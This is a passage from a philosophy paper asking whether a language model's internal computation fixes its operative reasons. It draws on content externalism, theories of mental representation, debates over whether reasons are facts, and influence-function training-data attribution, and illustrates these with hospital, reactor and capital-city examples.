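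The abstract proposes either giving up interpretivism or finding stricter constraints that leave only one interpretation. Charity is an obvious candidate, because it favours the interpretation on which more of the model's beliefs are true. But which interpretation that is depends on how common measles actually is. Suppose two hospitals use identical copies of the model. Among patients with neither a rash nor a note, half have measles at one hospital and 18% at the other. Charity would favour the first interpretation at one hospital and the second at the other, so the two copies would have different reasons even though they compute the same thing.

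## How the environment fixes what a reason is about

The principle of charity gave the two hospitals' models different reasons because it ties the interpretation of a system to the facts around it. Someone who rejects interpretivism could still argue that identical models can have different reasons:

1. An operative reason has a content, such as that the patient has a rash.
2. Reasons with different contents are different reasons.
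3. What a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings or history, so internal duplicates can have states with different contents.
4. Therefore, internal duplicates can have different operative reasons.

If this is right, the determination claim is false, and the recoverability claim fails with it.

The third step relies on content externalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines as the position that contents depend "in a constitutive manner" on the external world. Everyone agrees that our surroundings cause many of our beliefs. Externalists add that the surroundings are part of what makes a belief about one thing rather than another.

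### States and what they are about

One could resist the argument by saying that a model's reason is simply the internal state that caused its answer. Philosophers call such a state the vehicle of a representation, and they call what it represents the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both. The online post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes one paper that describes weights as connecting features, which can only be true of vehicles. Another paper gives a dog's snout as an example of a feature, which uses the word for content.

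An operative reason is a consideration, so it has to be a content, even though the vehicle carrying that content does the causing. A vehicle such as a list of numbers can't count in favour of a diagnosis, and it can't be false, as Othello's reason for killing Desdemona was. If reasons were vehicles, internal duplicates would automatically share them.

A difference in content may not always make a difference in reasons. Two doctors in different cities may each diagnose measles because "my patient has a rash". They are thinking about different patients, but it would be natural to say that they had the same reason. If we count reasons this way, identical models might always share their reasons, even when the models' states are about different things. Philosophers who believe in narrow content develop this idea.

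### Twin Earth and arthritis

The best-known argument for externalism is a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that a substance called XYZ takes the place of H2O, filling the lakes and falling as rain. In 1750, before anyone knew what water was made of, a man on Earth named Oscar says that water is wet, and so does his duplicate on Twin Earth. Oscar is talking about H2O. His twin has never come across H2O or heard of it, so it is hard to see how he could be talking about it too. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what his words refer to, and other philosophers extended the conclusion to beliefs.

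According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, this example is flawed because human bodies consist mostly of water, so Oscar and his twin can't be exact duplicates. Some of Putnam's other examples, including one about diseases, avoid this problem. People identify a disease by its symptoms, but they assume the symptoms have an underlying cause, and that cause determines which disease it is even before anyone discovers it. We can therefore imagine a Twin Earth where a different virus produces the fever and rash of measles. Doctors there would call the illness "measles", but it would be a different disease.

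Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that what a person's belief is about also depends on how other people use words. In his example, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, unchanged internally, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments. There, his belief would be about that wider range and might well be true. Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts, so his conclusion isn't limited to natural substances and diseases.

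Gabriel Segal rejects both arguments. People once reasoned about witches and phlogiston, and these concepts helped to explain what they did, although the concepts referred to nothing in their surroundings. Segal suspects that the surroundings aren't needed to explain reasoning about water either. He also thinks that someone who believes in arthritis of the thigh has a different concept and wrongly associates it with the word "arthritis".

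The example of witches may show why Oscar and his twin behave alike, but it doesn't show that they are thinking about the same liquid. Segal's reply to Burge is also hard to accept. If a doctor told the man that arthritis affects only joints, he would probably agree that he had been wrong about arthritis, which suggests that he had been thinking about arthritis all along.

Externalism may not apply to all content, however. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if duplicates could use it to refer to different things without either of them deferring to other speakers. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero", "and" and "friend" don't seem to be. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it may therefore have had reasons that any internal duplicate would share. But Chalmers accepts that almost any expression could vary in meaning between duplicates if they defer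 to others about what it means. A language model could be an extreme case of deference, since it learned all its words from people's use of them.

### Two models that say "water"

Language models make better duplicates than people do, because their weights and activations contain no water. Suppose Earth and Twin Earth both developed language models before chemistry. Writers on the two planets produced the same strings of letters, and engineers trained a model on each set with the same program and the same random starting numbers, so the two models have identical weights. On each planet, a gardener types that a plant's roots have been standing in water for a month and asks whether the plant will survive. Both models compute the same activations and answer "no".

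Replacing the state for "standing in water" would change both models' answers in the same way. But if externalism is true of these states, the models had different operative reasons, because the model on Earth relied on the roots' standing in water and the model on Twin Earth relied on their standing in XYZ.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. This is a reply to the possible objection that neither model has any thoughts about a liquid because neither has ever encountered one. Their example is Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel actually proved this, so when Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His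 word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, whereas the same sentence traced in the sand by ants, by chance, wouldn't refer to anyone.

A model trained on the sentence that Luke read seems more like Luke than like the ants. People used the words in its training text to talk about Peano, and this history may give the model's words a reference even if the model has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, and they allow that it might belong to many communities at once, which could make the reference of its words indeterminate. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) similarly argues that generated words get their reference from the original text through an appropriate causal chain, even without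 human supervision.

Inherited meaning might determine what a model's words are about but not what its reasons are about. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. Whether the sentences mean anything when he says them is a separate question from what he believes. Similarly, the word "water" in the model's output might refer to water even if no state inside the model did. To apply the externalist argument to reasons, we need a theory of how internal states get their content.

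### How a network's states could get their content

On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. Suppose one state in the hospital's model is active when a prompt describes the typical signs of measles. On Earth, its activity raises the probability that the patient has measles, while on Twin Earth it raises the probability of the other disease. Chalmers notes that some informational theories rely on correlations in the system's current environment. If those theories are right, moving the model to Twin Earth could change what its states are about without changing any number in it.

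According to causal theories, a state's content depends on what normally causes it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such theories explain why a photograph of one identical twin is a picture of her and not of her sister, although it looks equally like both. A text-only model never encounters a cat, but cats cause people to write about them, and that writing causes activity in the model.

Such a long chain makes it hard to say which link the state represents. In the hospital, the state might be about any link from the rash, through what the doctor saw and typed, to the tokens the model received.

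*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a further difficulty about mistakes, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse seen in poor light triggers someone's "dog" state, we want to say she has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and she has made no mistake. Likewise, if descriptions of insect bites sometimes activate the model's rash state, a theory of representation has to explain why this is an error.

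Fodor's own solution was that the mistaken cause depends on the correct one. A mule painted to look like a zebra can trigger someone's "zebra" state only because zebras do, but zebras would trigger it even if painted mules didn't.

Teleological theories hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. They explain error as a failure to perform that function, as when a heart fails to pump. According to Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, these theories explain error better than their rivals, but they are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend partly on its history.

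Functions usually come from evolution. Language models didn't evolve, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to evolution to give them functions too. Natural selection keeps traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, and training keeps weight settings that reduce errors. Unlike random mutation, training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the error, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes create a standard of success and failure.

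It is less clear what function training creates. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns only to predict the next word. The rash state's function might therefore be to predict words like "fever", not to track anyone's skin. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses another answer, given by Coelho Mollo and Millière. They doubt that pre-training alone usually gives a model functions that involve the world, but think that later training can, when it pushes the model to match its answers to the facts. They also suggest that pre-training might be enough for something like a board game, if the text includes enough recorded games for the model to infer the rules.

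According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleological theories is that functions are too indeterminate to fix exactly what a state represents. If doctors reported rashes accurately throughout a model's training text, training would have favoured the same state whether its function was to track rashes or only reports of rashes. A hospital could strengthen the case for rashes by training the model on cases where its own staff had checked the patients.

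Structural theories look more promising for the determination claim. On these theories, states represent things in the world because the relations among the states mirror the relations among those things. For example, models trained only on text represent colours in a pattern that partly matches the similarities people see between them. But Goldstein and Levinstein admit that several sets of things could have the same structure, so structure alone may not determine which set the states represent.

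The scoring formula 2R + 3N − b is an extreme case. A bank could use it with R for late payments and N for low income, and the arithmetic would be the same as in the hospital's program. Geiger and colleagues face a similar limit with the network that compares two pairs of inputs. They say that an internal variable represents "these two are the same" because of its place in the computation, but they also have to assume what the inputs represent. A full language model has a much richer structure than either example, which would rule out most alternative interpretations but not XYZ, because the twin models have exactly the same structure.

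Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As models improve, inputs that produce similar activations in one model increasingly produce similar activations in others, and Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that this match doesn't show what any state represents. The twin models would match perfectly, although one was about water and the other about XYZ.

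### A model that nobody trained

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" walks and talks as the human would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a strictly historical theory his states aren't about anything. Davidson accepted this, according to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, but many philosophers find it absurd. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues in which Swampman was the most important reason for not accepting a teleological theory.

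A random number generator could in principle produce weights identical to those of the hospital's model, though this is extremely unlikely. The random model would diagnose measles exactly as well as the original. But on a strictly historical theory, none of its states would be about rashes or measles, so it would have no operative reasons. It would therefore differ from the original more than the twin models differ from each other, since both twins had a reason.

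Nicholas Shea defends a less strict theory, which Landau and Keren recommend for AI. He accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled contents, but thinks Swampman would acquire them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The random model couldn't do this in ordinary use, because its weights would stay fixed. But Shea also allows functions to come from design, or from whatever makes a successful pattern persist. If the hospital tested the random model and kept it because its diagnoses were correct, this might be enough to give it contents. The model would then acquire reasons when the hospital approved it, without any change inside it, just as a stone can become a paperweight without changing.

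One could instead treat the random model as if training had produced it, because this helps predict what it will do. According to a comment in the online discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, this abandons the historical theory, since content would no longer consist in what actually happened.

The theories give different verdicts about what the measles state represents. In the original model on Earth, it represents measles.

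| Theory | Trained duplicate on Twin Earth | Random duplicate on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, using present correlations | The other disease | Measles |
| Causal | The other disease | Measles, once doctors use it |
| Teleological | The other disease | Nothing, until it acquires a function |
| Structural | Whatever the original's structure fits | Whatever the original's structure fits |

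The Swampman case is a good reason to doubt that content depends only on the past, since the hospital could rely on the random model just as much as on the original. But it doesn't support the determination claim, because informational and causal theories that let the random model have thoughts about measles still imply that the duplicate on Twin Earth has thoughts about a different disease.

### Externalism for machines

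Cappelen and Dever think that what a network represents depends largely on its environment and on the people around it, and that interpretability researchers have mostly looked for this content in the wrong place. Similarly, studying a gold coin's atoms wouldn't explain why it is valuable, because its value depends on how people use it.

Cappelen and Dever also think that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to humans. One such theory might say that a man's visual experience represents a snake, and not just a thin coloured shape, because his ancestors evolved among dangerous snakes. An AI system has no ancestors, so Cappelen and Dever propose to keep the general pattern of such theories and remove the details that apply only to people. The score that Lucie's bank gave her, for instance, is about creditworthiness partly because engineers trained the network on millions of old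 cases that human assessors had scored. With different training data, the same initial program could have learned to guess people's politics.

They adapt an idea from Timothy Williamson to decide which details to remove. Suppose Alex, who thinks he can read character in faces, looks at Bea and judges that she has three traits. She has none of them, but a stranger in New Zealand called Ceres has all three. An interpreter who wanted to make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible would have to say he was thinking about Ceres. Williamson proposes that the interpreter maximise Alex's knowledge instead. Alex can know that Bea is in front of him because he sees her, but he can't know anything about Ceres by reading Bea's face, so he is thinking about Bea.

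Cappelen and Dever instead favour whichever theory of content gives the interpreters the most knowledge, since people attribute contents to AI systems in order to learn things. This could make content depend even less on the model's internals, because two groups with different interests might learn more from different theories. It would also not suit the hospital, which wants to know what its model relied on rather than which description would teach it the most.

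Their account works best for outputs. They leave for later what internal states represent and how to understand the network as refusing Lucie's loan for a reason. The network's training history may explain why the output 550 represents a credit score, but not why Lucie's score was so low. To find that out, someone would have to vary the inputs or look inside the network.

### Adding the environment to the evidence

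Chalmers considers three ways for interpretability research to accommodate externalism. The simplest is to give the investigator facts about the environment as well as the computation. The difficulties he sees are that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify these facts and that some may be unknown. This approach gives up the claim that a model's reasons can be recovered from its computation alone, but researchers already work this way.

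In 2024, researchers analysed the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes each activation vector using a few active units out of millions. One unit was especially active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge. They concluded that the unit stood for the Golden Gate Bridge.

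To name the unit after the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers had to know which bridge the texts and pictures were about. On a Twin Earth with its own San Francisco, researchers with an identical model would have named the same unit after their own bridge, and the numbers wouldn't show that either group was wrong. Other bridges can activate the unit too, so the researchers also faced the disjunction problem of deciding whether the unit responds to those bridges in error or represents them as well.

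Probes depend on outside facts in the same way. To train a probe to detect whether a patient has a rash, researchers have to know which patients in the training examples really had one. Such facts are easy to establish in a board game, where researchers can work out the position from the moves, but much harder to establish in a hospital. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar problem for attempts to find a system's goals by looking at its internals, because the system's environment partly defines those goals.

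The Jacobian lens has this problem too, even though its labels come from the model's own vocabulary. When it labels a direction "spider", it supplies only the word. A researcher who concludes that the direction is about spiders is relying on what English speakers use the word for.

### What narrow content is enough for

Another of Chalmers's responses is to look only for narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends on nothing outside the system. Wide content also depends on the system's surroundings. Chalmers thinks all mental states have both kinds. Oscar and his twin have beliefs with different wide contents, but in some sense they both believe that the clear liquid around them is wet. If we tell reasons apart by their narrow contents, internal duplicates always have the same reasons, provided the basing relation doesn't depend on history.

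Narrow content is enough for the hospital to identify which reason the model acted on. Moving the model to Twin Earth might change what its states for the rash and the note are about, but it wouldn't change which of them produced the diagnosis.

Narrow content is also enough to predict what the model will write, because duplicates give the same probabilities to the same words on every prompt. Fodor argued for narrow content on similar grounds. He held that beliefs cause behaviour because of their contents, and that a thing's power to cause effects depends only on its internal properties. An astronaut, for example, isn't stronger on the Moon just because she can lift more there. He concluded that the contents that explain behaviour must be narrow.

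Burge replies that we often classify causes by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste would be different kinds of organ even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. This seems right about organs, but a surgeon who only wanted to know how fast the organ would pump could ignore the difference. Similarly, the hospital can predict the model's words without knowing whether the model's reasons are about measles or the disease on Twin Earth. But it needs to know which disease is involved to predict whether a patient will recover, because a drug that works against measles might do nothing against the other disease.

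Narrow content isn't enough to determine what the model's reason was about. The truth of that reason depends on whether this patient has this kind of rash, and the hospital has to know that before it can judge whether the diagnosis was well founded.

Some externalists, including Burge and Robert Stalnaker, doubt that narrow content is useful. One difficulty is expressing it, since many ordinary words have wide contents. Chalmers suggests replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". This works for Oscar, but a language model runs in a data centre, and the liquid around it might be coolant. The description "whatever the people who wrote the training text called water" would pick out the right liquid on each planet, but it would turn a reason about a plant's roots into one about writers and their vocabulary, which seems wrong.

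The philosopher Justin Fisher has argued that nothing mental depends only on a creature's internal state. He imagines a species whose brains work only because pulses of cosmic rays hit them every hundredth of a second, and another whose brains work only without the pulses. For a moment, a member of one species could have a brain physically identical to that of a member of the other, although one is driving a car and the other is playing the saxophone. Chalmers concedes the point and adds the requirement that duplicates must also be disposed to go from one state to the next in the same way. Fisher's example doesn't count against the narrow contents of a model, because internal duplicates share these dispositions by definition.

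Chalmers's remaining response combines the other two. An investigator would use facts about the environment where she had them and narrower descriptions where she didn't. For most of the hospital's log she could write "rash" and "measles", since she knows where the prompts and the training text came from. But she might find a state that responds to a group of symptoms that no doctor has connected. She could log it as "whatever causes these symptoms", and change the entry if someone discovered the cause.

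## Reasons that are facts in the world or lie in the training data

Narrow content addresses the worry that two identical models might be thinking about different things. But even if two runs of one model are about the same thing, some philosophers would say that the model had a different reason in each, because it had access to the facts in only one. Another worry is that a model's reasons may include evidence that it learned from but no longer stores.

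### A true report and a forged one

Suppose a power company uses a language model to monitor a reactor. On Monday the cooling fails, a sensor reports that the core is dangerously hot, and the model recommends a shutdown. By Tuesday engineers have repaired the cooling, but an intruder sends the model a forged report with the same text. The model computes the same numbers and makes the same recommendation. Its training is the same on both days and both reports are about the same reactor, so even a content externalist has little reason to say that its internal states are about something different on Tuesday.

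We would naturally say that the model recommended a shutdown on Monday because the reactor was hot, which is a fact about the reactor. *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* (Alvarez, 2016) defends "factualism", the view that all reasons are facts. Its main rival, psychologism, holds that reasons are mental states, or facts about them. On that view, the model's reason was its own state of taking the reactor to be hot.

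Factualists argue that psychologism misdescribes what people reason from. Othello despairs when he learns of Iago's deceit. Alvarez points out that he discovers Desdemona was not unfaithful, but it is still true that he believed she was, so his belief can't have been the consideration that moved him. Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, compares a woman who calls the police because she believes someone is constantly following her with a man who goes to a doctor because he has the same belief and suspects paranoia. The man's reason is that he believes he is being followed, whereas the woman's is that someone is following her.

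Jonathan Dancy adds that a person's reason must be able to count in favour of what she does, and a state inside the model normally can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reply is that the state only has to represent the fact that counts in favour of the action.

Those who think reasons are mental states can argue that nobody has a reason without being in some mental state, and that the simplest explanation is that the reason is the state. But as *Epistemic Reasons II* points out, both sides accept that there are states, contents and a relation of being someone's reason. They disagree only about what stands in that relation, so neither theory is simpler.

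### What the deceived model had

On Tuesday the reactor wasn't hot, so the model's reason can't have been the fact that it was hot. Dancy answers that a reason can be something false. On both days the model acted on the same consideration, that the reactor was hot, and on Tuesday the model was mistaken. Dancy rejects psychologism, but he can accept its claim that internal duplicates have the same reasons.

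Alvarez disagrees. She thinks it sounds paradoxical to say that Ellie's reason for pushing you is that you are stepping on her toes when you aren't. Ellie has only an apparent reason, she argues, and an apparent reason is not a bad reason, just as a forged Chagall is not a bad Chagall. Similarly, if the police arrest a suspect because a witness reports seeing him near the scene, but the witness actually saw somebody else, it turns out that they had no evidence against him. On this view, the model had a reason on Monday but not on Tuesday.

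Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter. Dancy finds nothing wrong with saying that a man's reason for doing something was that it would increase his pension, and adding that he was mistaken. Alvarez's comparison with forgery is more useful because it shows why someone might need the word "reason". An art dealer needs a word that excludes fakes, and an engineer deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know whether the reactor really was hot. Someone checking how the model reasons needs a word that covers both the day the reactor was hot and the day it wasn't.

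Hornsby allows that a false belief can give someone a reason. Sam might head for a café on Beech Street because he wrongly thinks that Ann is waiting there. But she denies that all reasons are like this. If Ann is there and Sam knows it, he is also going because she is there.

### Responding to a fact

Hornsby concludes that to act because of a fact, one has to know it, and that a true, justified belief is not enough. In her example, a friend who wants to keep Edmund away from the middle of a pond tells him the ice there is thin, without knowing whether it is. Edmund believes this and skates at the edge. The ice happens to be thin, so his belief is true as well as justified. But the thinness of the ice played no part in what the friend told him, so it isn't why he keeps to the edge.

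Suppose that on Wednesday the forger sends the same report again, and by coincidence the cooling has failed again. The model is now in Edmund's position. The theories describe the three days as follows:

| View | Monday: true report, hot reactor | Tuesday: forged report, normal reactor | Wednesday: forged report, hot reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologism | Its state of taking the reactor to be hot | The same state | The same state |
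| Dancy | That the reactor is hot | The same consideration, now false | The same consideration |
| Alvarez | The fact that the reactor is hot | No reason, only an apparent one | The fact, unless acting on it requires knowing it |
| Hornsby | What it believes, and also the fact | Only what it believes | Only what it believes |

An investigator can tell Monday from Wednesday by intervening outside the model. Cooling the reactor on Monday would have changed the report and therefore the recommendation, but on Wednesday the forged report would have stayed the same. Changing the model's activations could not reveal this difference, because it lies in the connection between the reactor and the text.

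Dependence of this kind may differ slightly from knowledge. In a well-known example, a man driving through a district full of barn façades happens to look at the one real barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Dustin Locke's argument that the man could still drive towards it guided by the fact that it is a barn. If the reactor had ten sensors and the intruder had taken over nine, a model that happened to read the tenth would be in a similar position. Its recommendation would depend on the temperature, but it could easily have received a false reading. Locke's verdict seems right here, since the model received a genuine reading from the reactor. An investigator would still have to inspect the sensors to find this out.

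### Whether duplicates share an explanation

A critic could reply that the factualist has merely added a fact about the reactor to a complete explanation. The model took the reactor to be hot every day, and on this view that explains why it recommended a shutdown on Monday as well as on Tuesday. Cunningham, in *The Formulation of Disjunctivism about ϕ-ing for a Reason*, calls this the Common Kind View and counts Dancy among its supporters. Disjunctivists such as Hornsby reject it, holding that someone who acts on a belief is either responding to a fact she knows or merely acting on what she believes, and that responding to a known fact is more than acting on a true belief.

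Cunningham distinguishes two claims that the critic might be making. One is that "because the reactor was hot" and "because the model believed that the reactor was hot" are the same explanation in different words, and the other is only that they are explanations of the same kind. Different explanations can be of the same kind, as "the tree fell because a strong wind hit it" and "his face is numb because the dentist gave him an anaesthetic" are, since both give causes. "The wall is hard because it is made of bricks" is an explanation of another kind, since it says what the wall consists of. Disjunctivists deny both of the critic's possible claims. In Cunningham's view, a belief that explains an action whether or not the person knows the relevant fact explains it by making it appear that something is the case, whereas an explanation by a fact depends on a different relation, which holds only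 when the person knows the fact.

This second relation seems to add nothing to the mechanism, because replacing the model's state for "the reactor is hot" would have the same effects on all three days. But it does help predict what happens next. Hornsby refers to examples from Timothy Williamson in which someone's knowledge explains her action better than her belief does. If the model could consult other working sensors before it acted, it would probably stand by its recommendation on Monday and withdraw it on Tuesday. Someone who knew only the model's state and the first report couldn't predict that difference.

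The dispute may be partly about words. Cunningham (2021), in *The matter of motivating reasons*, applies a test from Chalmers in which we ban the disputed term and see whether the parties still disagree. Without the word "reason", everyone can agree that the model was in the same state each day, that it treated the reactor's being hot as favouring a shutdown, and that it was responding to the heat only on Monday. Cunningham still thinks that something substantial is at stake. He thinks the usual arguments for saying that reasons are mental states, or can be false, rely on a broadly Cartesian picture of rationality, which he rejects for misrepresenting what deliberating is like and why being rational matters ethically.

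Hornsby agrees that the good and bad cases share an explanation, and this agreement matters more for the determination claim than the dispute does. Nothing in the sensor example stops the internal computation from determining that shared explanation, but the computation can't determine whether the model was responding to a fact. The forged report is therefore a clear counterexample to the determination claim if operative reasons have to be facts, but not if they can be false, as Othello's seems to have been. Appealing to narrow content doesn't remove the counterexample, because the contents were the same in both cases.

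### Evidence that nobody remembers

The sensor example concerns a conclusion about something in the prompt. Models also answer questions from what they learned in training. If a prompt asks only for the capital of Australia, a model says "Canberra", but nothing in the prompt is evidence for that answer. The model's evidence, if it had any, was in the documents it trained on.

Alvin Goldman raised a similar problem about people. A woman reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has found no other evidence. Her belief still seems justified. Someone who read the same claim in a disreputable source and then forgot the source would seem less justified, even if both people now had the same memories and feelings of confidence.

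*Epistemic Reasons II* rejects the theory that a belief's reasons are only its original causes, because people can lose old bases for a belief and acquire new ones. A person who first heard about broccoli from a friend and later studied nutrition may no longer rely on the friend. Swain's theory avoids this objection because it counts original causes among a belief's reasons but allows others too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the theory, a person's reason can be something she has now or had earlier, provided that having it at that time is a cause of her current belief.

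Theories that require a reason to sustain the belief can't count forgotten evidence as a reason. Their supporters can say that the woman has a present reason instead. She feels sure that broccoli is healthy, and she knows that such feelings have usually been right. A model might have a similar reason if it had an internal state that tracked how reliable its recall was and helped produce the answer. An investigator could look for such a state and intervene on it. If the investigator found none, a sustaining theory would imply that the model's belief about Canberra has no operative reason, however good the documents were.

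That isn't absurd, because Goldman's example is about justification, and the two readers could differ in justification without differing in their present reasons. Goldman explains justification by the reliability of the process that formed and kept a belief, and the *New York Times* may be a more reliable source. So the example shows that history can affect how well justified a belief is, but not that a forgotten article is still the reader's reason for it.

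Barnett (2022), in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, argues that the usual motives for saying that justification depends only on internal factors allow past mental states to count as internal. Applied to a model, this would let an investigator use checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save during training. A checkpoint records the model's earlier internal state but isn't part of the finished model's internal computation. Someone could therefore accept Barnett's argument, say that everything relevant to a belief is internal, and still reject the determination claim.

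Training also differs from reading. The woman understood the article and drew a conclusion from it. When a model trains on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a separate program changes the weights to make "Canberra" more probable. The model may represent the sentence's meaning while this happens, but it doesn't decide to believe it. On Turri's theory, the sentence would be a reason only if its effect manifested one of the model's cognitive traits, and the change to the weights seems more like a manifestation of the training program's traits. Swain's theory is similarly hard to apply, because it is unclear whether a network in training ever "has" a document as a reason.

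### Measuring what a document contributed

Training-data attribution tries to identify which training documents are responsible for a model's output. The direct method is to train the model again without a document and see what changes, but this takes a whole training run for each document or group of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It asks how an answer would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. In words, the formula is:

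influence of a document on an answer = how the answer changes as the weights change × the inverse of the curvature × the document's push on the weights.

The curvature is how sharply the training error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A given push moves the weights less when the error rises more sharply.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and answers "Canberra" if w is above 0 and "Sydney" if it is below. Each document pulls w towards some value d. Training minimises the average of ½(w − d)² over the documents, which sets w to the average of the d's. The curvature is 1, so a document's influence on w is d − w. With the four documents below, w is 1.5.

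| Document | d | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3 | 1.5 |
| Encyclopedia | 3 | 1.5 |
| News report | 2 | 0.5 |
| Quiz page that says "Sydney" | −2 | −3.5 |

Each document makes up a quarter of the training data, so removing one should change w by about minus a quarter of its influence. For the quiz page, this predicts that w would rise by 0.875, to about 2.4. Retraining on the other three documents gives about 2.7. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the rise, because it describes changes much smaller than removing a quarter of the data.

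Real models add other sources of error. For a model with a billion weights, the curvature of the loss is a table of 10^18 numbers, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models before then.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't identify the model's reasons. The quiz page has the largest influence in the table, but the model answers "Canberra" despite it. A document can also raise the probability of the right answer without mentioning Australia, for instance if the model learns from it that questions about capitals should be answered with the name of a city. Such a document helps explain why the model gives the answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is correct.

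Influence can also miss evidence. Suppose the training data had been four travel guides, each with a d of 1.5. Then w is again 1.5, and every guide has an influence of exactly 0, because giving any of them more weight would not change the average. Yet the guides are all the evidence the model had. This is another case of overdetermination, like the rash and the note.

### The same weights from different documents

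The two toy models have the same weight, 1.5, and give the same answer to every question. The weight alone doesn't show whether a model was trained on an atlas, an encyclopedia, a news report and a quiz page, or on four travel guides. An influence function can't recover this from the weight, because computing one requires each document to calculate that document's push on the weight, and usually the whole training set to calculate the curvature.

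Two large models trained on different texts would almost certainly end up with different weights, and the weights may preserve some traces of the texts. If a model recites a long passage word for word, it probably trained on that passage or on a quotation of it. But identical weights from different data are possible, and that is enough to test the determination claim. The theories disagree about what the belief in Canberra rests on:

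| Theory | Model trained on the first four documents | Model trained on the travel guides |
|---|---|---|
| Original causes | The documents that taught it the answer | The guides |
| Swain | Those documents, if the model ever had them as reasons | The guides, on the same condition |
| Sustaining causes | Only states that it has now, if any | The same states |
| Dispositions to revise | Whatever it would give up the answer without | The same |

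If either of the first two theories is right, the determination claim is false for what a model learned in training, but it may still be true for conclusions the model draws from a prompt. For example, the hospital's model may diagnose measles because of the rash, and its duplicates would do so for the same reason, even if they learned from different textbooks that such rashes indicate measles.

The argument from facts also applies to training. A forger who knew nothing about Australia could write all of one model's training documents and name Canberra as the capital by chance. A second model could learn from honest geographers and end up with the same weights. If someone asked where to find the British High Commission in Australia, both models would reason that it is probably in the capital and answer "Canberra". On Hornsby's view, only the second can be giving that answer because Canberra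 is the capital. The first is like Edmund, except that its unreliable source was its training documents rather than a friend.

A belief's history matters when the evidence for it turns out to be flawed. If a journal retracts a study of measles rashes, a hospital that uses the model will want to know which of the model's general beliefs came from that study. The weights may show that the model holds such a belief and how strongly it affects a diagnosis, but the hospital would need the training records to find out whether the belief came from the retracted study.

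## Whether the computation itself depends on the environment

Computational externalists hold that which computation a system performs depends partly on its environment. A model that learned from honest geographers and a duplicate that learned from a forger may have different reasons for answering "Canberra". Externalists think two such models can also differ in the computation they perform, though it seems obvious that they perform the same one.

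This view goes beyond content externalism, which concerns only what a system's states are about. *Miscomputing Individualistically* accepts for the sake of argument that causal connections to water can affect the content of our thoughts, but denies that they must therefore affect the computation underlying those thoughts. If computational externalists are right, two models with the same weights and activations might reach the same answer by different steps. That would matter for basing because, on McCain's theory, an intermediate conclusion may be the direct reason for an answer.

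### One gate, two functions

Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each carrying a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. Someone who reads high as 1 and low as 0 will say the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. Someone who reads the voltages the other way round will say it computes OR, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0.

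| Inputs | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

A record of a model's weights and activations avoids this particular ambiguity because it already consists of numbers. Those numbers depend on how the engineers who designed the chips decided to read the voltages.

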